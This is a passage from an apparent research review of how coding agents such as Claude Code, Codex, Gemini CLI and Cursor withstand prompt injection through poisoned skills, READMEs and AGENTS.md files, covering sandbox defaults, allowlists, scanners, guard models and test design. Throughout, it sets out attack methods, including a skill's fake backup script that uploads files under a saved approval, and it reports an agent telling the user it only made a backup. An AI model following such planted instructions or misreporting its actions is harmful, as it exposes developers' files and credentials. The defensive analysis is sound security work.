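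None of the three lists includes AGENTS.md or a project's CLAUDE.md. Agents sometimes need to edit these files, for example when /init drafts a CLAUDE.md, so blocking every change would break a normal feature. But leaving them writable lets a sandboxed command plant an instruction that every agent on the project reads in its next session.

### What each agent allows by default

The same payload can have different results on two agents whose users kept the default settings, because those defaults differ. The entries for Codex come from OpenAI's documentation as of May 2026. The others come from Anthropic, Cursor's *Run Modes*, Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* and *Trusted Folders*, and the findings on folder trust already described.

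| Agent | Sandbox | Network for shell commands | What can run without a person | Folder trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | Open; with the sandbox on, new domains need approval | In Auto mode, actions the classifier approves; with the sandbox on, most sandboxed commands | Covers every folder below a trusted one |
| Codex | On; writes limited to the project and temporary folders | Off | Reading, editing and running commands within the project | May stay read-only until the user trusts the folder |
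| Gemini CLI | Off | Open, even in the default macOS sandbox | Tools the user has set to run automatically | Feature off; if on, an untrusted folder's settings and MCP servers don't load |
| Cursor | On for shell commands that can work within it | Limited to a built-in list of domains and any the user or project adds | Sandboxed commands, pre-approved calls and calls the classifier approves | Command-line version asks, with yes as the default answer |

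Of the four agents, Codex has the strictest defaults against a payload that needs the network. Gemini CLI has the loosest, because even after a user turns on its macOS sandbox, the network stays open until they choose a different profile. Google also describes a separate sandbox for individual tools but explains only how to turn it off, so some protection may already be on by default.

GitHub Copilot's hosted agent also restricts network access, and its command-line version asks users whether they trust a folder. But the findings on both versions don't establish how Copilot handles an unapproved command on a developer's own machine.

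Defaults also change quickly. On 22 May 2026, Cursor deprecated its setting for asking about every action. A week later it introduced Auto-review, in which a small model reviews calls that can't run in the sandbox, as the recommended default. In *An important update*, Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving free users and subscribers to Google's consumer plans on 18 June, with Antigravity CLI as its replacement. Companies with licences and users with paid API keys kept access, so findings about Gemini CLI's defaults now apply mainly to them.

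If the sandbox can't start, for example because the computer lacks a required component, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, whereas Cursor asks the user to approve each command. Claude Code has a setting that makes it refuse to start instead.

### One upload in three setups

Suppose a project contains a harmless test file with a unique marker, and its README includes an instruction for agents to send the file to an outside address that the tester controls. The agent's model has processed the instruction and is about to follow it.

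If a person must approve each command, the harness shows the upload command and waits. An unfamiliar address in the command gives the person a good reason to decline, which keeps the file on the machine. If they approve, nothing else prevents the upload, because the network is open. If the README had instead asked the agent to run a script named something like "check project", the approval prompt might show only that name.

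With automatic approval and an open network, nothing outside the model is guaranteed to stop the upload. Cursor's Run Everything mode has neither a sandbox nor a classifier, so the file reaches the tester. A classifier might stop the upload, but it is another model making a judgement. The Friendly Fire attack got a hostile program past automatic approval in both Claude Code and Codex, and Cursor warns that its own classifier can allow calls the user would have blocked.

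In a sandbox with an address allowlist, the command can start without an approval prompt and read the file, but the upload fails because the proxy blocks the tester's address, which isn't on the list. Hiding the upload in a script makes no difference, because the same limits apply to the script.

Some routes remain open in this third setup. Claude Code may propose rerunning the failed command outside the sandbox, which normally prompts the user in Manual mode. Its web-fetching tool bypasses the sandbox's proxy. A command could also copy the marked text into a source file, which a developer might later publish without noticing. An administrator can switch off the unsandboxed retry, but closing the other routes requires separate rules or a review of the changed files.

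An allowlist could also remove most of the gap that Ning and colleagues found between Codex and Claude Code in attacks that send data to an outside server. If it excluded the attackers' servers, both success rates should fall close to zero, however often each model complied. But it would do little to stop the attacks that falsified the agent's work, because an agent can falsify a report without contacting an outside server.

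### Approvals that cover more than the user intended

In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) tested what happens when a user turns off approval prompts for one kind of command. They took Anthropic's published skill for editing PowerPoint presentations and added a step telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script actually uploaded the presentation to an outside server.

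The experimenters then asked Claude Code to change a slide. Editing a slide normally involves several Python commands, and when Claude Code asked for permission to run them, the experimenters chose the option not to be asked again. The malicious script was also a Python command, so the earlier approval usually covered it. Claude Code uploaded the file without asking again and told the user that it had made a backup.

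The user in this test reasonably approved a harmless command, but Claude Code saved the approval as permission for a type of command that included the harmful one. A skill with a broad allowed-tools field can produce the same result without any choice by the user. Schmotz and colleagues don't report the number of runs, so "usually" can't be converted to a rate, and the permission system has changed since October 2025. But a broad approval can still have a similar effect. According to Anthropic, a saved rule that matches a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox, so a rule the user accepted to avoid prompts can also remove the network limit.

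The same skill failed on Claude's web version, where the sandbox allowed network traffic only for package managers. A network limit can therefore stop an unchanged payload that works on another product. The experimenters then adapted the attack to put a password from the last slide into a web link in Claude's answer, which would leak the password if the user opened the link. The sandbox didn't prevent this because the user's browser, not a sandboxed command, would make the connection.

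A person who reads every prompt can still approve a harmful command if its text doesn't reveal what it will do. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research programme. The researchers built a repository with ordinary setup instructions and a Python package designed to fail the first time the agent used it. The error message recommended an initialisation command. That command started a script, which fetched text from a record the attacker controlled and ran it, giving the attacker remote control of the developer's machine.

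The malicious text was never in the repository, so neither the agent nor a human reviewer could find it there. The command also looked like a normal response to a real error. 0DIN recommends that agents show users what a command will execute, not just its text. This would help with scripts already on disk, but an attacker can change remote content between the check and the run. Few users would also read a long script before every setup step.

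A network limit can stop an attack even if nothing has identified the content in advance. With Codex's default settings, the script would have no network access, so it couldn't fetch its instructions. In Claude Code's sandbox, an ordinary lookup of the attacker's record would probably fail too, and the connection back to the attacker would work only if the host were approved. But a user who believed that setup required the network might grant access, which would let the attack continue.

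### Sandbox settings that come with the project

A repository can contain sandbox settings as well as instructions. Cursor combines the permitted domains in a project's sandbox file with those in the user's own, unless a team administrator has set a list. Under these rules, a malicious project could add its own server to the allowlist before its payload tries to use it. Claude Code also accepts some project settings that loosen the sandbox, including a list of commands to run outside it, unless an administrator's or a command-line policy governs the sandbox. A project can't switch off Claude Code's file limits altogether.

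Vendors have narrowed these routes. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could re-enable the unsandboxed retry after the user had turned it off. Google's trust feature for Gemini CLI ignores the settings in an untrusted folder and warns about any that would disable the sandbox, but it is off by default, so many users may never see the warning. A company can avoid much of the problem by setting the policy centrally, where a project can't change it.

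### Blocked installs and permitted harm

Sandboxes interfere with ordinary work because installing packages requires network access and many development tools write outside the project. Gemini CLI may ask for extra permissions before installing npm packages. Docker, which runs containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to permitted hosts.

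Users may respond to a strict sandbox by turning it off, which removes its protection. One user on Cursor's forum wants to bypass the sandbox because so many commands fail in it (*Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*). Another post, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, reports that the sandbox in Google's Antigravity blocked the project's own Python environment. The blogger DeepakNess turned off Antigravity's sandbox after repeated requests to run the same repair command. These three complaints don't show how common the problem is.

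Claude Code users can often permit one more folder or domain instead of exempting a whole program from the sandbox. This is safer because, if an exempted program runs files from the project, the agent can write a malicious file and have the program run it with the user's full access.

An address allowlist also has to include sites that host other people's files. Cursor's default list includes github.com and several cloud storage services. Developers need many of these addresses to download packages, but an attacker may be able to receive data at some of them. Anthropic warns of this risk with github.com, and Guan's attacks used GitHub to collect stolen credentials. A program may also be able to disguise its destination, because Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name the command supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Shorter lists reduce the risk. When its own staff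 use Codex, OpenAI permits only expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Even a perfect network block would not stop an agent from adding harmful code to a project. NVIDIA turned off the agent's internet access in its test of a malicious dependency, yet Codex still added the five-minute delay to the program. Both the planted AGENTS.md and the altered code were in a folder where Codex was supposed to work. The delay would take effect when someone ran the finished program, probably outside any sandbox. The PackHallu attack could cause harm in the same way if an agent wrote a malicious import and a developer later installed the package. To catch such changes, someone has to review the code or test it in an environment with similar limits.

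### A common policy and a common implementation

A company whose developers use several agents can give them all the same policy. For example, it could forbid network access except to listed addresses, allow writes only in the project, and protect every agent's skill folders. Developers keep their existing tools, but each vendor's sandbox enforces the policy in its own way, so the result may differ between products and even between operating systems. According to xAI, a Grok agent profile meant to block network access for programs started by a command works on Linux but not on macOS. Codex has a built-in sandbox for native Windows, but Claude Code does not.

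The company could instead run every agent inside the same kind of container or virtual machine. The same network rules and file limits would then apply to every harness, including its MCP servers, hooks and built-in tools. Docker offers one such product, which can run both Cursor and Claude Code. It runs Cursor without approval prompts by default and can keep the user's Cursor credentials outside the sandbox. Cursor still reads the project's AGENTS.md inside the sandbox, so the payload still reaches the model, and the sandbox only limits the consequences.

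If all of a company's agents share a container system, a flaw in that system could expose every one of them, whereas a flaw in one vendor's proxy affects only that vendor's users. Using separate vendor sandboxes only partly reduces this risk, because they share components. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor all use Seatbelt on macOS, and Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap on Linux. A serious flaw in either component could let the same malicious program escape the sandboxes of several competing agents, even if their policies and models were completely different.

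## Do scanners, warnings and safety training protect every agent equally?

In tests, the effect of scanners, warnings and safety training has varied widely with the model, the harness and the kind of attack. These defences aim to keep a malicious instruction away from the agent or get the model to reject it, and they depend largely on a model's judgement of text and code. A sandbox acts later, and blocks a forbidden upload whichever model requested it.

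### Scanners

A scanner examines a skill before any agent loads it, so users of Codex and Claude Code get the same verdict. Ning and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, Cisco's Skill Scanner and Snyk's Agent Scan, on their benchmark. They tested Cisco's with two different language models. They counted a detection only if the scanner flagged the planted payload and not something in the original skill.

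| Scanner | Fixed-payload attacks detected | Self-mutating attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Cisco, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| Snyk | 7.4% | 9.9% |

A scanner is independent of the agent, but these results show how much its performance can depend on the model it uses. Opus 4.7 was also the more resistant of the two models when it ran as an agent. But it had an unusual advantage as a scanner because it wrote the attacks and may have recognised its own style.

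The scanners would probably do better against cruder malicious skills, since the agent that wrote these attacks could check its drafts with another detector and revise them. Detection rates alone don't show whether a scanner is useful, because a scanner that flagged every skill would detect every attack. Ning and colleagues don't report how often the scanners flagged clean skills.

Scanners miss some attacks because the skill's folder doesn't contain the information that would expose them. For example, a skill that uploads a finished report to a server may be legitimate if the server belongs to the user's company, but malicious otherwise. The scanner has the server's address but no information about who the user is, what task they will set or which uploads they expect. A payload made up of ordinary steps can therefore look harmless to any scanner, whatever agent later runs it.

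A scanner that gives the same verdicts for every agent also doesn't protect them all equally. Cisco's scanner, running Opus 4.7, misses 44.4% of the fixed-payload attacks. If a company blocked every skill it flagged, ASR on Codex with GPT-5.5 would fall from 81.4% to between 25.8% and 44.4%, depending on how many of the detected attacks would have succeeded. On Claude Code with Opus 4.7, ASR could fall from 27.4% to zero, or not fall at all if the scanner missed every attack that succeeds against the agent. That overlap seems more likely when the scanner and the agent use the same model, so a company may get more protection from a scanner that uses a different one.

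### Warnings and security rules in the prompt

Ning and colleagues also added a short warning to the agents' prompts. It said that attackers may plant harmful instructions in skills, and that agents should read skill files carefully, keep to the user's task and disregard anything that conflicted with it. They tested the warning on the 30% of attacks within each type of harm that had the highest average ASR across six agent configurations. It reduced ASR in some configurations, but ASR stayed above 70% in nearly all configurations.

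That figure applies only to unusually successful attacks, so it doesn't show how much the warning would help against weaker ones. Claude Code and Gemini CLI had the warning in the system prompt, while Codex and OpenCode had it in AGENTS.md, which Codex passes to the model in a user message. If the warning worked better on one agent than another, its placement could be part of the reason.

Zhu and colleagues tested more specific rules in their poisoned repositories, such as not running unverified code and asking before making network requests. They added the rules to a set of ordinary skills, so their effect is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

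| Codex with GPT-5.4, about 640 runs per row | ASR | Agent alerted the user | User's task succeeded | Task succeeded and attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills or rules | 22.6% | 10.5% | 64.3% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% | 57.2% | 41.2% |

The rules raised the alert rate by 4.7 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The attack success rate fell by 3.2 points, but not by a statistically significant amount. If the runs are treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points in the attack success rate to a rise of one or two.

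Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between alerts and prevention to timing, since an agent often warns the user during or after the attack. A late alert still lets the user replace a stolen password, but it doesn't prevent the theft. Rules in the prompt also help little when a test program loads the poisoned file and the agent never reads it.

### Guidance written from known attacks

Longer and more specific guidance has produced much better results, though against a different kind of attack. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShield*, had a language model write security guidance from known attacks, then put up to 10,000 characters of it in the system prompt. They tested six models in mini-SWE-agent. Guidance covering all categories of attack reduced the average ASR for harmful commands from 67.4% to 43.6%. Guidance for a single category reduced it to 14.5%, but operators can use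 it only if they know in advance which category the agent will face.

These results don't contradict the other two studies, because the harmful instruction comes from a different place.

| Study | Source of the harm | Guidance | Attacks tested | ASR with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | A poisoned skill | Short general warning | The most successful 30% | Above 70% in nearly all configurations |
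| Zhu and colleagues | A poisoned project file | General security rules | The full benchmark | 22.3%, from 25.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | The request itself | Detailed rules based on known attacks | Half of a benchmark, with the other half used to write the rules | 43.6%, from 67.4% |

Wu and colleagues used RedCode, a benchmark in which the agent's assigned task is itself harmful, so an instruction to refuse harmful requests directly addresses the problem. In the other two studies, the user asks for something legitimate, and the agent has to notice that one step doesn't belong. Wu and colleagues say they make no separate claim about injection through project files. Testing their guidance on the poisoned skills would show whether its detail helps there too.

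The guidance also had an advantage because it was based on attacks similar to those in the test. To check how well it worked on unfamiliar attacks, Wu and colleagues left out one category at a time when writing it. On DeepSeek V3.2, ASR for the omitted categories was 43.9%, compared with 79.0% without guidance, so a good part of the protection carried over. But they didn't test attacks designed to get around this guidance. They used only two ready-made ways of rewording the requests, and even these made some versions of the guidance less effective.

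The protection also varied between harnesses. The table shows how often four models refused harmful commands when given single-category guidance based on records of their earlier failures.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.8% | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 85.6% | 85.9% | 81.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.1% | 93.3% | 95.6% |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 78.9% | 20.2% | 37.0% |

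Seed 1.6 Flash refused most harmful commands in mini-SWE-agent but only a fifth of them in OpenCode, where the guidance reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 58.4%. GPT-oss-120B almost never refused in mini-SWE-agent, yet most attacks on it failed there because the agent attempted the task without completing it. Some of those failures may have been refusals that the scoring missed, or formatting errors, since the three harnesses use different formats for tool calls. Wu and colleagues also wrote new guidance for each harness, so differences in the text may explain part of the variation.

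Guidance based on known attacks rarely made the models refuse legitimate work. Across 731 ordinary programming tasks, it caused refusals in at most 0.14% of cases on average. Guidance based on past failures was less predictable, and one version made Qwen3-Coder-Next refuse 16.3% of the tasks. The tests measured only each model's first response, so they don't show whether the guidance made agents worse at finishing their work.

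### A second model that checks each step

A guard model can examine an agent's actions as they happen, which gives it context that a scanner lacks. Ning and colleagues tested two models on 200 recorded runs. They gave each model the user's task, the skill files and the agent's steps so far, and asked it to allow or block the next step.

| Guard model | Type of attack | Successful attacks missed | Runs blocked although the attack had failed |
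|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Fixed payload | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Self-mutating | 12% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Fixed payload | 36% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Self-mutating | 44% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Terra caught nearly all the successful attacks but also blocked about two-fifths of the other runs. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer runs but missed many more attacks. Each percentage would fit a sample of about 50 runs, which would put the margin of error at up to 14 points.

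Some of the blocks in the last column may have been justified, because every run contained a poisoned skill and an agent could have started to follow the payload before the attack failed for another reason. A test on clean skills would give a better estimate of how often a guard disrupts ordinary work. If GPT-5.6 Terra blocked clean runs at the same 42% rate, and 10 runs in every 1,000 contained an attack that would otherwise succeed, it would stop nine or ten attacks but interrupt about 416 other runs, and few users would keep it switched on.

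### Safety training in browsers and in code

Safety training changes the model itself, so its protection might carry over to every agent that uses the model. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) compared the same versions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in two settings. As browser agents, they did tasks such as requesting leave on a website, where hidden text, pop-ups or altered page elements were meant to divert them. As coding agents, they loaded malicious skills designed to upload secrets or send the project to an attacker's repository.

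| Model | Browser attacks that succeeded | Best coding attack | All coding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 140 for the two models together | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | As above | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 |

The samples are small, so even with no successes in 140 attempts, the true success rate in the browser could be as high as 2.6%. Saban also excluded 18 attempts on a banking task because the correct answer had changed during the experiment. The attack had appeared to succeed in two of them.

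Sonnet's average attack success rate of 33.3% on the coding attacks is misleading. Saban tried three attacks on it, and one worked every time, accounting for all 40 successes, so the other two must have always failed. An attacker who can try several skills before publishing one needs only one that works.

The browser resistance seems to come from training. In 24 of the browser runs, Saban varied Sonnet's system prompt, and the model resisted even when the prompt told it to follow any instructions on the page. Saban concludes that training protects models much better against attacks in browsers than against malicious skills, probably because researchers have tested browser attacks more.

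That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it separately from other possible causes. The attack texts, the attacker's goals and the scoring all differed along with the setting, although Saban states that only the setting changed. The browser attacks approximated techniques from other papers, while the coding attacks have version numbers as high as 41, which suggests they went through many more revisions. An agent also has better reason to obey an installed skill than a web page. A cleaner test would put the same request in a web page, a README and a skill, and check for the same harm each time.

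Coding agents are not always easier to attack. In the Gray Swan competition, where people could revise their attacks after each failure, attacks succeeded less often against coding agents than against agents using other tools. Most of the coding scenarios did not involve installed skills, so this result and the earlier one could both be right.

Developers' own scores need the same care. According to Saban, Anthropic reported that browser attacks succeeded in 1.29% of scenarios on Sonnet 4.6, down from 49.36% on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran the test itself and allowed repeated attempts at each scenario, which is harder to withstand than a single fixed attack. But the score covers only browser use, and Sonnet 4.6 followed one of Saban's malicious skills every time. Saban also notes that OpenAI acknowledged a remaining injection risk when it released its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex.

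Neither developer's statement measures how well late-2026 models resist prompt injection in coding tasks. To compare a newer model's score with independent results, a reader would need to know which harness the developer used, how many attempts each attack had, and whether the attackers could change their text after a failure.

### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

A harness can also limit what untrusted text can do without relying on a model to recognise an attack. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) works out the sequence of actions from the user's request before it processes any untrusted text. That text can then supply a value, such as a date in an email, but can't add an action. FIDES (Costa et al., 2025) labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks the labels before an action uses the data.

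Fixing an agent's plan in advance works well when the user's request determines the steps. If someone asks an agent to email a report to a colleague, the agent has to find the report, look up the colleague's address and send the message. A malicious sentence in the report can't add a second recipient, because the plan already specifies where the address comes from.

Programming tasks are harder to plan in advance because the steps depend on what the agent reads in the project. If the user asks an agent to fix a failing test, the error message determines which file the agent opens, the code in that file determines what it changes, and the project's instructions may determine which command runs the tests. A plan made before reading any of these would have to leave most steps open.

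Labels have a similar problem. Once the agent has read an untrusted file, anything it writes could reflect that file, so the untrusted label spreads to its new code and commands. Treating the whole project as trusted would avoid this, but it would also mean trusting a poisoned AGENTS.md. As a reasonable compromise, the harness could trust only files that a maintainer has reviewed, though some malicious changes get through review.

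Even a perfectly enforced plan doesn't control what a program does when it runs. For example, if the user asks the agent to run the tests, malicious code in a test file can run as part of the approved plan. Zhu and colleagues consider CaMeL and FIDES valuable starting points for coding agents but warn that checking every action thoroughly would slow the agents down. They recommend a light check for routine edits and a stricter review of configuration and test files before anything runs them.

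Like a sandbox, these designs restrict actions from outside the model that reads the untrusted text, so they could protect different models in the same way. Each vendor would still have to decide which files to trust, which means instructions in the same AGENTS.md might be able to determine one agent's actions but not another's.

### A test across models and harnesses

None of these studies ran the same attacks and defences on every combination of model and harness. A test that did would show whether a defence fails because of the model, the harness or both. It would need to run several models in a shared harness, such as OpenCode, as well as in their own vendors' harnesses. Some vendors' harnesses may not accept rival models, in which case the results from the shared harness would provide a common basis for comparing the others.

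Each attack should put the same payload in the file that each harness normally loads. A second run with the original file name would show how much of the protection comes from a harness not reading the file. The attacks should include prose and scripts, and testers shouldn't discard an attack because one agent resisted it. They should also run every task with a clean copy of the files to count needless refusals and blocks. Isolated containers, fake secrets and mock servers would keep the attacks from harming anyone.

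| Outcome | How to record it | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Log whether the agent opens or runs the planted file | Resisting the payload from never meeting it |
| Action | Log the attempted command or edit, even if something blocks it | The model's compliance from the limits around it |
| Harm | Check the files and the mock server afterwards | An attempt from actual damage |
| Alert | Record when the agent warns the user | A warning that could prevent harm from one that comes too late |
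| Task success | Run an independent check of the user's task | Useful caution from doing less work |

A user may not notice an attack that leaves their work intact. In the benchmark of poisoned skills, the user's task also succeeded in 48.1% of the runs where a fixed-payload attack succeeded, averaged over six configurations. Resisting an attack can also interfere with the user's task. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 61.4% of tasks with clean skills but only 47.6% with poisoned ones, perhaps because it sometimes rejected useful parts of a skill along with the payload.

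The test would have to be large, because distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 40% one takes roughly 400 independent runs per configuration. Running a hundred attacks four times each would reach that number, but repeated runs of one attack provide less information than runs of different attacks. Testing twelve configurations with and without one defence would require 9,600 runs, not counting runs without an attack. Using the same attacks throughout would help, because the testers could compare results attack by attack.

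Defences also need different test procedures. A scanner needs to examine each folder only once, and testers can combine its verdict with the results from every agent. Testers should put a warning in the same position in every harness's prompt where possible. A guard has to run live because an agent may try another route after being blocked.

Finally, testers should let attackers adapt to the active defence, with the same number of attempts against each combination of model and harness. The testers could then run each successful payload unchanged on all the other combinations. If a payload that gets past a warning on one model works on that model in every harness but on few other models, the weakness is mainly in the model. If it works on many models in one harness but on few in other harnesses, the harness is the better place to fix it.
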